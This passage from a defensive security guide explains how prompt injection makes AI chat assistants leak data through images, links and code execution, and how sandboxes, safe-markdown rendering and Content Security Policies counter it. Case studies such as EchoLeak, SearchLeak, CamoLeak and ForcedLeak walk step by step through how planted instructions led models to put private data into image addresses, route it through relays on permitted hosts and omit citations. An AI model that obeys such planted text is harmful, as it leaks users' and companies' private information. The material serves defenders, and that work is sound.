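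LangChain published a warning the day after Unit 42's report and then lengthened the blocklist. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026) records that attackers could bypass the longer list too, until version 0.0.52. As in Langroid's SQL agent, the weakness was the blocklist. Python has so many indirect ways to call a dangerous function that nobody is likely to list them all.

Vanna, a library that answers questions about a database, had a similar flaw in its chart feature, which was on by default. After running a query, Vanna prompted the model for Python code to draw a chart and ran that code with exec. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) describes an attack in which the model wrote a query that contained the attacker's text but was valid and harmless, so a check on the SQL would have found nothing wrong. The text then became part of the chart prompt, and the model included the attacker's code in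 its answer.

Vanna's maintainer responded with advice in the *Hardening Guide* for developers who offer the feature to other users. They can run the chart code in a sandbox, or replace the function that generates the code with one that returns nothing. With the second option, Vanna draws standard charts and analysts lose only custom ones. Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package, versions [0,]* (2024) listed no fixed version for a second report of the same flaw, so updating the library would not have been enough.

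PandasAI, another data-analysis library, tried to clean the generated code before running it. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports that the company's researchers bypassed the cleaning by calling modules that the permitted libraries had imported. The maintainers' first fix, in July 2024, dealt with the attack NVIDIA had shown them, but in November NVIDIA demonstrated others. The maintainers also added an extension that runs the code in a sandbox and a model that reviews the code, though an attacker might deceive the model.

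### Moving the code into a sandbox

When a product is meant to run code, the developer can't remove the sink but can limit what the code can reach. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) explains that the operating system should enforce these limits because an application can inspect the first command it runs but not what that command starts afterwards. Operating-system limits apply to every process in the sandbox.

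NVIDIA considers three controls mandatory for coding agents: blocking network connections except to known destinations, blocking writes outside the working folder, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. Configuration files need their own rule because the agent's software may read them outside the sandbox, and some can start programs. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that researchers planted lasting instructions for OpenAI's Codex in AGENTS.md, a file that guides coding agents. Under NVIDIA's rule, developers have to edit such files by hand.

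The sandbox should also contain no secrets, even if its network access is blocked. In NVIDIA's tests, some agents had passwords or access tokens in the environment where their code ran. When network rules stopped the testers from sending these out, the testers got the agents to print them in the chat. If a task needs access to another system, NVIDIA recommends a short-lived token that permits only that task.

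Sandboxes vary in how strongly they isolate code. A container separates programs but normally shares the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it isolates code more strongly. NVIDIA says the delay this adds is often modest compared with the time a model takes to answer. It also advises destroying and recreating sandboxes regularly, so that one task's data don't remain for the next.

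Running a sandbox takes work too. Migdał and Hejman, in *Sandboxing AI-generated code*, describe a chart generator that first ran its code in the user's browser. They moved the code to AWS Lambda, Amazon's service for running code on demand, because running it in the browser caused problems for users and developers. Pigment (2026) found that a simple search for forbidden imports avoided starting containers for code that was bound to fail. Pigment does not rely on the search for security, because code can still reach operating-system functions through a permitted library such as pandas.

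The shop's analyst may not need a sandbox. If the model picks a chart type and columns from fixed lists, ordinary code can draw most charts of delivery times. For the others, the shop can start a fresh virtual machine with a copy of the delivery data, stripped of names, and no passwords or network connection. The machine should return a picture rather than a web page, which could carry a script or an outside address into the analyst's browser. The analyst can no longer fetch live exchange rates or install a library halfway through a task, and has to ask a developer to add them beforehand.

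## Rendering only a safe subset of markdown

The support assistant can no longer write SQL or choose which web pages to open, but its answers still appear in a browser that displays markdown. An image planted in the summary of the morning's mail would send a customer's details to a stranger. To prevent this, the shop can have the chat render only a short list of formatting elements, called a safe-markdown subset, and drop everything else or show it as plain text.

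### From markdown to a web page

Markdown goes through four stages before anyone reads it.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Text | `**Late** parcels` |
| Syntax tree | A paragraph that contains a "strong" element with the word "Late", followed by the text "parcels" |
| HTML | `<p><strong>Late</strong> parcels</p>` |
| Browser | The word "Late" in bold, followed by "parcels" |

unified's *react-markdown* describes a widely used component that does this for React, a library for building web pages. It uses one program, remark, for markdown and another, rehype, for HTML, and it builds the elements of the page from the syntax tree. Many alternatives insert a finished string of HTML into the page instead, which gives an attacker's markup a more direct route to the browser.

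The syntax tree is a good place to enforce the subset because the parser has already classified each piece of text. A program that works on the text alone has to infer this from the punctuation and can get it wrong.

### Images first, then links

Images are the most dangerous element because they can leak data without a click, as with the planted summary. The image doesn't have to exist. In a demonstration in Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents*, an agent produced an image address containing a developer's secret key. No picture appeared in the chat, but the request for it still delivered the key.

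A link can carry the same data, but only if someone clicks it. The attacker can make a click more likely with tempting link text, and can also use the link to lead staff to a fake login page. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat* recommends not rendering images or links. If an application has to show them, it should connect only to sites on an allow-list.

### What to keep and what to drop

A complete ban on links would annoy staff who open tracking pages all day, so the subset below keeps them under conditions.

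| Element | Risk | Rule | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, emphasis, lists | Text that imitates the application's own notices | Keep, inside a box that marks the text as the assistant's | Nothing |
| Tables | Links and images inside the cells | Keep, and apply the same rules to each cell | Nothing |
| Code | Someone copies a harmful command and runs it | Keep as text, with no "run" button | Running code with one click |
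| Raw HTML | Scripts, forms, frames and more ways to load images | Drop, or show as text | Folding sections and coloured text |
| Images | The browser contacts the address unasked | Drop, or show only pictures that the application looks up itself | Pictures from other websites |
| Links | A click sends whatever the address contains, or opens a fake page | Allow https only and show the destination; where a short list of sites is enough, allow only those | Links that open a mail program or another application |
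| Diagrams | Labels and shapes can contain links, HTML or images | Show the source as code, or draw the diagram in isolation and display a picture | Diagrams with clickable parts |
| Formulas | Some commands create links, load images or expand without limit | Keep, with those commands off and a size limit | Very little |
| Embedded styles | Styles can load backgrounds and fonts, or cover part of the page | Drop | Colours and custom layout |

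An element not in the table appears as plain text. If a later version of the parser supports a new notation, staff will see stray punctuation until a developer decides whether to add the notation to the table.

Staff at the shop still need to see customers' photographs of broken goods, so the model can supply an attachment number. The application looks up that number within the open case and inserts the picture from the shop's own server, so the model never writes an image address.

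Diagrams can get past checks on the markdown tree. Mermaid, a popular diagram library, reads its instructions from an ordinary code block, where a program checking the tree finds no image or link. Mermaid then draws the diagram in the browser, after the checks have finished. Its default setting deals with scripts by encoding HTML in labels and disabling clickable parts, but a flowchart can still include a picture from a web address. The shop can show diagram source as code, since customer service staff seldom need a flowchart. An engineering company might instead draw diagrams on a server with no network connection and send the browser a finished picture.

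Formula libraries are safer with their default settings. KaTeX, for example, blocks commands that load images or create links unless the developer sets the "trust" option. A strict HTML sanitiser would remove many of the style attributes that KaTeX's output relies on, so a developer may run KaTeX after the sanitiser. Nothing then checks KaTeX's output, so protection depends on the "trust" setting. A developer should also limit the size of symbols, because one enormous symbol can cover the rest of the chat.

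### Checking the tree

The application applies the subset in five steps:

1. **Parse the markdown with the parser that will render it.** Two parsers can read the same text differently, and an attacker can look for text that one treats as plain and the other treats as an image.
2. **Keep only the listed types of element.** The program visits every part of the tree, including table cells and list items, and replaces anything unlisted with its text.
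3. **Resolve and check every address.** It turns each address into its complete form before comparing it with the rules.
4. **Convert the tree to HTML and sanitise the HTML.** A sanitiser removes elements and attributes that are not on its own list, in case the conversion or an extension added something unexpected.
5. **Render the result without changing it again.** If a later component adds HTML, step 4 has not covered it.

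Step 3 causes the most trouble. In JavaScript, the shop's check for links might look like this:

```javascript
const LINK_HOSTS = new Set(["shop.example", "courier.example"]);

function checkLink(address) {
  const url = new URL(address, SHOP_SITE);   // an invalid address causes an error
  if (url.protocol !== "https:") return null;
  if (url.username || url.password) return null;
  if (!LINK_HOSTS.has(url.host)) return null;
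  return url.href;
}
```

The second line of the function completes a shortened address as a browser would. The fourth line rejects addresses that put a user name before the real site, which can make a stranger's address look like the shop's. The fifth compares the whole host name, just as the manuals tool compared whole folder names. The function returns the completed address, so the browser receives exactly what the code checked. If the function returns nothing or fails, the chat shows the link's text without the link.

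### Why searching the raw text fails

It is tempting to skip the tree and delete anything in the text that looks like an image or an outside link. The trouble is that markdown has several ways to write the same thing. These two lines produce identical links:

```markdown
Track the parcel [here](/track).

Track the parcel [here][parcel].

[parcel]: /track
```

Markdown's inline form for links and images keeps the text and address together. The reference form puts the address elsewhere, possibly at the end of a long answer, and has shorter variants that leave out the label. Many parsers also turn a bare address into a link, and some accept raw HTML. *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) notes that renderers and sanitisers treat these forms differently. In a demonstration against Google Antigravity, a coding tool, Odson and Morris used planted text to request the same image in five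 forms because only one had to get through.

Deleting forbidden text from the middle of a line can also create an image the developer wanted to remove, because the text on either side may join to form working markdown. Searching for forbidden text also damages harmless answers. A code block that explains how to write a markdown link contains the same characters as a real link, and only a parser can distinguish them.

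A tree check is safer than a search pattern when the developer overlooks a notation. In remark's tree, for example, reference links have a different type from inline links. If the developer allows only the inline type, reference links appear as plain text, whereas a search pattern that missed them would leave them working. Both forms become the same kind of element after conversion to HTML, so a check at that stage catches both. TanStack's *Security* describes a markdown renderer that runs the developer's address check during parsing and includes reference-style addresses.

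Some applications don't control the renderer, for example when an agent posts a comment on GitHub, so they have to sanitise the markdown and pass it on as markdown. Socket's *markdown-to-markdown-sanitizer* provides a package that does this, but warns that the approach is generally less secure than sanitising the final HTML and recommends the package only when a third party does the rendering.

### Answers that arrive in pieces

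If a chat displays an answer while the model is still writing it, the application has to make each partial version safe before sending it to the browser. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* reports that in the SearchLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the browser requested an image before the protection took effect.

The application can't check each chunk of a streamed answer separately, because an address may be split across two chunks. A reference-style image is also just text until the line that gives its address arrives. So the application adds each new chunk to the answer so far, parses the whole text again, and passes only checked output to the browser.

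Unfinished addresses also need care, because "shop.example" may turn out to be the start of a longer host name that belongs to someone else. The simplest rule is to show a link as plain text until it is complete. Some renderers close open brackets and asterisks in a half-written answer, and they have to do this before the checks run.

Parsing a long answer again each time a few more words arrive takes time. The application can save work by storing finished paragraphs, but a later line can turn plain text in one of them into a reference-style link. Leaving reference-style links out of the subset prevents this, though readers occasionally lose a clickable link when the model uses that form for innocent reasons.

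### Libraries and their defaults

Libraries can do most of this, but a developer has to know what each one was built to stop. Sanitisers such as rehype-sanitize and DOMPurify mainly prevent cross-site scripting. An image from a stranger's site contains no script, so they let it through. Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, publishes separate components that restrict which sites images and links may point to. *harden-react-markdown* documents one of them, a wrapper for react-markdown. Another, rehype-harden, is part of the Streamdown renderer, and Streamdown's *Security* gives its settings.

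| Tool | What it is for | Outside images and links by default |
|---|---|---|
| rehype-sanitize | Removing dangerous HTML, using a list modelled on GitHub's | Keeps both |
| DOMPurify | Removing scripts from finished HTML | Keeps both, and keeps style attributes |
| harden-react-markdown | Restricting destinations | Blocks both |
| Streamdown | Rendering markdown with rehype-sanitize and rehype-harden | Keeps both, from any site |
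| TanStack Markdown | Rendering markdown, with raw HTML shown as text | Keeps ordinary web addresses |

Streamdown configures rehype-harden to accept any image, link or protocol by default, although the package's name could lead a team to assume that it restricts images. Streamdown's documentation calls these defaults permissive and suggests a stricter configuration for AI-generated text, with short lists of permitted addresses for links and images. To apply it, the developer passes Streamdown a new list of plug-ins, which replaces the old list completely. If the developer omits the sanitiser from the new list, the chat loses its protection against scripts, even though images are now restricted.

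The Vercel components check whether each address starts with a permitted prefix. The documentation for *harden-react-markdown* warns about open redirects, which are pages that send visitors on to any address included in the request. If a permitted site has one, an image address can start with the right prefix and still lead to the attacker's server. The developer should permit only one folder of images, not the whole site. Even then, an address can contain two dots that lead back out of the folder. The documentation mentions protection against this in one place but elsewhere leaves it to the web server, so the developer should test for it.

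Streamdown also lets a developer rewrite URLs. Its example sends every image request through the application's own image server, with the original URL attached. This hides the reader's IP address from the outside site, but it doesn't stop a leak. If the image server fetches every URL it receives, it will still send the customer's details to the attacker, so it needs its own allow-list.

The developer also has to decide what the reader sees in place of a blocked element. By default, harden-react-markdown puts a "[blocked]" label after a link's text and shows a placeholder for an image. It can also show the text alone or remove the element entirely. A visible label suits the shop better, because staff who see a blocked image in a complaint about a kettle have a reason to report it. If the chat removes the image silently, nobody learns of the attempt unless the application logs it.

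### How EchoLeak got through

Microsoft 365 Copilot had both a link filter and a browser rule, and the EchoLeak attack got past the two of them. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mail, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs got that material out:

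1. An outsider emails an employee. Microsoft's classifier, which looks for planted instructions, misses them because the email addresses its human recipient and never mentions an AI.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email, which has sections on many everyday topics, such as leave and joining the company, so that it matches many questions.
3. The model follows the instructions. It selects sensitive information from its input and writes it into the address of an image.
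4. Copilot's filter looks for outside links and images in the answer. It recognises the inline form but not the reference form, which the model has used.
5. The browser checks the image address against the site's Content Security Policy. The policy would refuse the attacker's site, but the address belongs to a Microsoft Teams service that the policy permits.
6. The Teams service fetches a second address contained in the first. That address leads to the attacker's server and includes the employee's data.

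The email also instructed Copilot not to cite it, so the answer gave the employee no clue about where the broken image came from.

The researchers' early version of the attack used a reference-style link that the victim had to click. Replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click, but the browser rule blocked the request. They then found a SharePoint page on the permitted list that would forward the request, although the victim first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. The Teams service did not require this.

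Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that the flaw was reported to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed its servers in May, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft found no affected customers. Ravia adds that, as far as his team knows, no administrator could have prevented the attack by changing a setting.

The defence in step 4 failed because it did not recognise reference-style notation. A filter applied after a parser had resolved the references would have treated reference-style and inline images alike. If the chat had rendered no images from the model's text, the zero-click version would have been stopped even if nothing had flagged the email, the address or the Teams service as suspicious. Stopping the link version would still have required a rule for links.

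According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has since begun to strip reference-style links and embedded images from outside material before Copilot reads it, and reportedly offers a way to exclude outside messages from some answers. Cleaning the input helps, but the application still has to check the output, because the model wrote the harmful address itself in step 3.

Ravia instead wants protections that detect what he calls an LLM scope violation, in which text from outside makes the model use private data that such text should not be able to reach. Aim Labs has developed a product that does this. Such a detector could help against attacks that don't involve the browser, but it has to classify each email by its meaning, and a classifier with a similar job failed in step 1.

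### Which defences might have worked

Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, map eight defences to the parts of the attack and mark where they expect each to succeed or fail. The mapping is theoretical. One sentence in the paper refers to tests, but according to its limitations section, the researchers neither reproduced the attack nor ran any experiments.

| Defence | Expected to stop | Expected to miss |
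|---|---|---|
| Marking outside text in the prompt | Scope violation; classifier bypass | Zero-click theft |
| Using only internal sources by default | Scope violation; link-filter bypass | Zero-click theft |
| Allow-list of output formats | Scope violation; classifier bypass; link-filter bypass | Automatic image loading; zero-click theft |
| List of permitted or forbidden addresses | Link-filter bypass; relay through a permitted site; zero-click theft | Automatic image loading |
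| Strict Content Security Policy | Automatic image loading; relay; zero-click theft | None marked |
| Image server that fetches only addresses the application has signed | Automatic image loading; relay; zero-click theft | None marked |
| Human review of outside content | Everything except the relay, which they mark as not applicable | None marked |
| Monitoring of outgoing traffic | None marked | Zero-click theft |

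The markdown subset that Reddy and Gujral recommend elsewhere in the paper includes "plain images", so it can't be expected to stop images from loading. The poor result in the third row, for an allow-list of output formats, therefore doesn't count against every safe-markdown subset. If the list leaves images out, the browser has no image to load, and the entry should change.

Some of the table's other entries are hard to reconcile with the attack. The address list is predicted to miss automatic image loading but stop the zero-click theft, which depended on that loading. A strict Content Security Policy is predicted to stop the relay, but it would do so only if it excluded every service that forwards requests. Copilot had a policy, and the relay still worked. Human review stops an image only if it happens before the browser displays the answer. A developer can use the table as a checklist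 of defences, but it provides no evidence on how well any of them works.

### What GitHub, Google and Dify chose

Vendors had seen this kind of leak long before EchoLeak. Embrace The Red traces it to a demonstration against Bing Chat. Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub Copilot Chat*, lists ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and Google NotebookLM as earlier examples.

GitHub's Copilot Chat extension for the code editor VS Code also rendered images, so instructions hidden in a source code file could make it leak earlier parts of a conversation. Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 25 February 2024, and GitHub confirmed a fix on 12 June. Accounts of the fix differ. Embrace The Red concluded that Copilot Chat no longer rendered markdown images, while Willison describes GitHub as disabling images from untrusted sites. Vulners' *Source Code and data exfiltration via Github Copilot*,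 which may concern the same flaw, also mentions trusted sites, along with warning dialogs for links.

The two versions of the fix differ in how well they protect data, because a trusted site may pass data on. GitHub disabled images in Copilot Chat completely after a researcher leaked private code through GitHub's own infrastructure in 2025, according to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*.

Checkmarx demonstrated an image leak in Microsoft's Copilot Chat in October 2025. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix, arguing that the attack required several unusual actions by the user, did not work reliably, and triggered warnings. Those actions may be less unusual for a developer who has to paste in text from many websites.

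Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) explains that a sanitiser in Gemini identifies images with external addresses and does not render them, so EchoLeak's zero-click route does not apply. This protection covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Google's office products. It did not cover Antigravity, another Google product that uses Gemini, which still fetched remote images in the chat when Odson and Morris tested it. A company with several chat interfaces therefore has to check the renderer in each one.

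Dify, an open-source platform for building AI applications, rendered images from any site and left its users to decide whether to restrict them. By default, no Content Security Policy did so. In *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend* (December 2025), veganmosfet built a chatbot from a standard Dify template and gave it two PDFs to consult, one with hidden text. When a user asked about that file's subject, the chatbot's answer sent the user's name to an outside server through an image. A developer who accepts the defaults therefore publishes a chatbot that can leak data this way. veganmosfet would prefer to turn off markdown and HTML rendering entirely, but that also removes headings, lists and tables, which carry little risk.

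Vendors differ less in how they handle links, because few of them have a complete solution. Gemini removes links that Google Safe Browsing, a service that identifies dangerous websites, considers suspicious. Checkmarx objects that an attacker can register a new site that the service has not yet identified. It reported the problem to Google on 5 October 2025. Four days later, Google closed the report, saying that the problem was infeasible to fix and the risk was not severe enough to track as a security bug.

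Google also uses redirects to slow users down when they follow links. Tenable's *The Trifecta* found that Gemini redirected links through a google.com address. Embrace The Red describes a similar redirect in Google Colab, a browser tool for writing and running code. The Colab redirect is meant to show a confirmation page before the user leaves. The user can then see an unfamiliar site name, but clicking through still sends any data in the link's address. More recently, Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes fixed rules outside the model that restrict which addresses Gemini can open or pass information to.

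Google has a harder problem than the shop because people expect a general assistant to link to the whole web. The support assistant needs links only to the shop's own site and its couriers' sites, so the chat can make only those clickable. For any other link, it can show the site's name as plain text and discard the rest of the address, where any leaked customer details would be. Staff who need the full address can open the customer's original email, which takes a few seconds longer.

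## Limiting which sites the browser may load from

The markdown checks run in the shop's code, and a single mistake there could let a planted image reach a staff member's browser. A Content Security Policy (CSP) adds a check in the browser. The shop's server sends the policy with the chat page, and the browser checks each address the page tries to load from against the lists in the policy. If the address isn't on the right list, the browser never contacts it, so the attacker's server receives nothing.

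The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains the CSP standard, and its *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) describes CSP as an extra layer that limits the harm from planted content but does not replace validation and encoding.

### How the lists work

A policy is a list of directives, each naming a kind of request and the addresses permitted for it. For example, `img-src` covers images and `script-src` covers scripts. `default-src` covers most kinds of resource that have no directive of their own, so once a policy has an `img-src` list, `default-src` no longer affects images.

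W3C notes that a policy prevents leaks only as well as its most permissive list of allowed sites. If a policy blocks everything by default but allows images from anywhere, an image request can still send data to any site. A policy without `default-src` also leaves a gap, because some requests, such as those that load a page before the user opens it, have no directive of their own.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a Microsoft 365 Copilot preview that displayed web pages written by the model. The preview removed image elements, and its allow-list for images blocked most other ways of loading one. The font list was more permissive, so a planted instruction could leak an email's contents by putting them in a font's URL. Microsoft fixed this in March 2026. The lists also differed between Copilot's own chat, SharePoint and Excel, because each host page had its own content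 security policy (CSP). Embrace The Red concluded that CSP was not a reliable security boundary in Copilot. A team that embeds one chat component in several pages needs to check each page's policy.

A CSP can block redirects to unlisted hosts, which the shop's check on addresses cannot do. The shop's code checks only the address in the answer, while the browser also checks where that address redirects.

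### A policy for the support assistant

The shop gives the chat its own host, assist.shop.example, which serves only the chat and the attachments that staff need to see. The policy is a single line, split here for reading:

```
Content-Security-Policy:
  default-src 'none';
  script-src 'self';
  style-src 'self';
  img-src 'self';
  connect-src 'self';
  frame-src 'none';
  form-action 'none';
  base-uri 'none';
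  frame-ancestors 'none';
  report-to csp
```

The word `'self'` stands for the host that sent the page. If the chat shared a host with the public shop, `'self'` would also include every redirect, search page and picture service on the shop's website.

| Line | What it does | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| `default-src 'none'` | Blocks every kind of resource that the other lines don't mention, including fonts and video | The company's own typeface, unless a developer adds a line for fonts |
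| `script-src 'self'` | Runs only script files from the chat's host, so a script inside an answer does nothing | Outside analytics and chat widgets |
| `style-src 'self'` | Accepts only style sheets from the chat's host | Styles written into the page, which some formula libraries need |
| `img-src 'self'` | Loads pictures only from the chat's host | Pictures from other websites |
| `connect-src 'self'` | Lets the page's scripts contact only the chat's host | Direct connections to outside services |
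| `frame-src 'none'` | Prevents an answer from embedding another page, such as a fake login form | Embedded maps and videos |
| `form-action 'none'` | Prevents a form in an answer from sending what staff type into it | Ordinary web forms; the chat sends messages by script |
| `base-uri 'none'` | Prevents planted HTML from changing where shortened addresses lead | Nothing |
| `frame-ancestors 'none'` | Prevents other sites from embedding the chat and tricking staff into clicking on it | Showing the chat inside another company tool |
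| `report-to csp` | Makes the browser report each blocked request to an address that the shop sets in a separate header | Time to read the reports |

According to CentralCSP, `form-action`, `base-uri` and `frame-ancestors` do not fall back to `default-src`, so a developer who sets only `default-src` leaves all three unrestricted. The `frame-src` line has no effect at present and is included in case someone later relaxes `default-src`.

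The reports are useful because a blocked image in a summary of the morning's mail probably means that someone attempted an attack. But each report includes the blocked address, which may contain a customer's details, so the shop should store the reports as private data. W3C also warns that an attacker can control text in the reports, so a page that displays them has to encode that text.

### What a CSP does not cover

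The largest gap is that the policy doesn't restrict which sites a person can reach by clicking a link. The standard lets a policy limit where forms send their contents, but the browser follows ordinary links to any site. The shop still needs its rule that only links to its own site and its couriers' sites are clickable. An attacker's script, if one ever ran, could also send the browser to a new page with data in the address.

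A CSP also has no effect on requests made by servers. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot in which a link started a prompt automatically. Copilot read the user's connected mail, added what it found to a web address, and opened that address with its own page-reading feature. The request came from Microsoft's servers, so the browser's policy did not apply. Microsoft released patches in August 2026, eight months after the report.

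A policy also can't protect a page that arrives without one. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Anthropic's desktop program displayed HTML files larger than 256KB by a different route, without the expected policy. A script in such a file could run and send out a developer's keys. Anthropic has fixed the flaw. A shop can avoid a similar mistake by adding the policy header at the web server, which every response passes through, and by checking that unusual responses, such as error pages and very long answers, include it.

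The policy also doesn't cover browser extensions or programs other than browsers. If the shop later builds a phone app that displays answers without a web page, the app will need its own restrictions.

### Permitting a site permits everything it does

Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* describes how text on a web page, such as a user's comment, could make Microsoft's assistant leak a summary of the page and the conversation by displaying an image whose address contained that summary. The researcher reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft announced a fix on 15 June. The old attacks no longer worked, apparently in part because a new CSP accepted images from only four Bing hosts.

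The new policy stopped the browser from contacting the researcher's server directly. But one of the four hosts it allowed was www.bing.com, and in 2026 researchers used a feature of that site to get data out of another Microsoft product. When a developer allows a host, the browser may use anything on it, including services the developer doesn't know about. Allowing only a single folder on a host helps less than it seems to, because the browser ignores the folder when it checks the destination of a redirect.

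Before adding an entry, the developer can ask five questions about it.

| Question | How to find out | Risk if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it redirect? | Look for pages that take another address as input, such as login pages | A redirect can lead to any folder on any permitted host |
| Does it fetch addresses on request? | Look for image search, resizing, translation and previews; submit the address of a server you run and watch its log | The service delivers data to whichever address the model wrote |
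| Does it host anyone's files? | See whether a stranger can open an account and get a folder or subdomain | The attacker can put a script or picture on a permitted site |
| Does it show its access logs to outsiders? | See whether account holders get logs or view counts for their own files | The attacker can read data out of the requests |
| Could its registration lapse? | Look up who owns the name and when it expires | Whoever buys the name next receives the requests |

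An allow-list entry is unsafe for scripts if the site hosts files uploaded by strangers. Leaking data through images also requires the attacker to see the requests, so access to the site's logs matters. Even a view count can be enough, because an attacker who has uploaded two pictures can learn the answer to one yes-or-no question by checking which picture's count went up.

Anyone reviewing a policy with a wildcard such as `*.bing.com` has to check every host under that name, including those the owner adds later. The policies that Embrace The Red found around Copilot were too long to check this way. They included test environments, entries that apparently contained employees' user names, and subdomains of a hosting service where customers control many of the names.

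Suppose a developer at the shop wants to add three entries to the image list.

| Suggested entry | What the questions reveal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The public shop, for product photos | It has a resizing service that accepts any address | Copy the photos to the chat's host |
| A cloud storage company, for old attachments | Anyone can rent a folder there and read its log | Move the attachments to the chat's host |
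| A courier, for its logo | The shop can't find out what else the courier runs on the same host | Save a copy of the logo |

The list remains `'self'`. In exchange, the shop has to update its copies when a product photo changes.

### SearchLeak

Copilot's search page for companies had a CSP and a safeguard against HTML in answers. SearchLeak, the attack in which the browser requested an image before the protection took effect, got past both. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the steps:

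1. The attacker sends an employee a link to the search page. The address is genuinely Microsoft's, so tools that block suspicious links let it through. The search text in the link contains instructions.
2. The employee clicks. Copilot treats the search text as a prompt and runs it, although the employee has typed nothing.
3. Copilot searches the employee's mail. The model writes an HTML image into its answer and puts a result, such as an email's subject line, into the image's address.
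4. The answer arrives in pieces, and the browser displays each piece at once. It therefore tries to load the image while Copilot is still writing.
5. The browser checks the policy. It would refuse the attacker's own server, but the image's address belongs to Bing, and the policy permits every Bing host.
6. Bing's image search accepts the address of a picture and fetches the picture to analyse it. The address it receives leads to the attacker's server and includes the subject line, which appears in the server's log.
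7. Copilot finishes its answer. The safeguard now wraps the HTML in a code block, so that the browser shows it as text, but the request has already gone.

An email's subject line may contain a login code that is still valid for a few minutes. Copilot could also search the employee's calendar and any company files they had permission to read.

In step 6, Bing acted as a relay, much as a Microsoft Teams service did in EchoLeak. Varonis notes that the attack needed all three weaknesses: the prompt in the link, the late safeguard and the relay. Fixing any one of them would have stopped this version. But an attacker might still plant the same text in an email if links could no longer start a prompt, or use another relay if Bing's image search were removed from the allow-list. Making the HTML harmless before the browser receives it would stop planted images wherever the instruction came from and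 whichever relay the attack used.

The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft assigned the flaw an official number on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical, although its standard severity score was only 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not need to act, and it found no sign that anyone had used the attack.

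Varonis makes five recommendations. Security teams should:

- watch for links to Copilot's search page that contain HTML or instructions about images;
- review the sites their policies permit, and treat any that fetches addresses supplied by users as a possible way out for data;
- sanitise streamed output when it is displayed, not afterwards.

Users should inspect links before clicking them and report odd behaviour, such as Copilot searching their mail unasked.

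Only the second and third items remove the weakness, and they have to be carried out by the company that runs the chat, since Microsoft's customers can't edit its policy. For customers, The Next Web suggests reducing how much material Copilot indexes, which would also limit the damage from the next flaw. Inspecting links is the weakest recommendation, because the link in this attack led to a real Microsoft page. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods of attacking Copilot, under the name ReLeak, on 5 December 2026.

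### CamoLeak and GitHub's signed addresses

GitHub had anticipated the relay problem. Its policy blocks images from sites it does not own, but people want to show outside images in their projects, so GitHub runs Camo, a proxy server that fetches them for the browser. When someone submits text with an outside image, GitHub replaces the image's address with a Camo address that contains a signature computed from the original address and a secret key. Camo refuses any address without a valid signature. A model does not have the key, so it can't write a customer's name into a new address and have Camo fetch it.

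CamoLeak, the attack that led GitHub to disable images in Copilot Chat, got around this without forging a signature. Legit Security explains that GitHub will sign an address for anyone who submits one. The researcher obtained a signed address for each letter and symbol in advance. Instructions hidden in a proposed code change then made a victim's Copilot display those images in an order that spelled out private text. The addresses contained nothing secret, but the researcher could read the text from the order in which requests reached their server.

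A choice among *n* addresses conveys log₂ *n* bits, so *k* images can leak up to *k* × log₂ *n* bits this way. With 64 signed addresses, 40 images are enough to leak a 40-character key. With only two addresses, the same key would take 240 images. Signing fewer addresses slows the leak but doesn't stop it, while limiting the number of images in each answer caps how much that answer can leak.

In the demonstration, Copilot leaked the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. The researcher reported the attack in June 2025, and GitHub fixed it by 14 August. OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates the public disclosure to 8 October. GitHub removed the sink by disabling images, so the quality of the proxy no longer mattered to the chat.

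### ForcedLeak and Salesforce's expired domain

One of Salesforce's permitted sites changed owners. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents that work with customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security firm Noma planted instructions in a web form for a company's potential customers. When an employee asked the agent about the new enquiry, the agent also collected other people's details and put them into the address of an image.

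Salesforce's policy should have blocked the image, but Willison notes that it still allowed every host under a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for about five dollars and received the data there.

Noma reported this on 28 July 2025. Salesforce regained control of the domain and corrected the policy. It then added a check on its own servers that prevents agents from sending output to addresses not on a trusted list. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the start of that check to 8 September and the public disclosure to 25 September.

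The server-side check is a useful second layer, but it also relies on a list, and an expired domain on that list would cause the same trouble. The permitted domain was presumably safe when someone added it, so a team has to keep checking each domain's registration while it is listed. An automatic monthly lookup of each domain's owner and expiry date would take little work.

### Ways to show outside pictures

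A developer whose users need outside pictures might think of a proxy first, since the browser then contacts only the application's own server. Like the image server in Streamdown's example, however, a proxy still leaks data if it fetches whatever address the model writes. Suppose the shop put one on assist.shop.example:

1. The model writes an image address that leads to an attacker's server and contains a customer's details.
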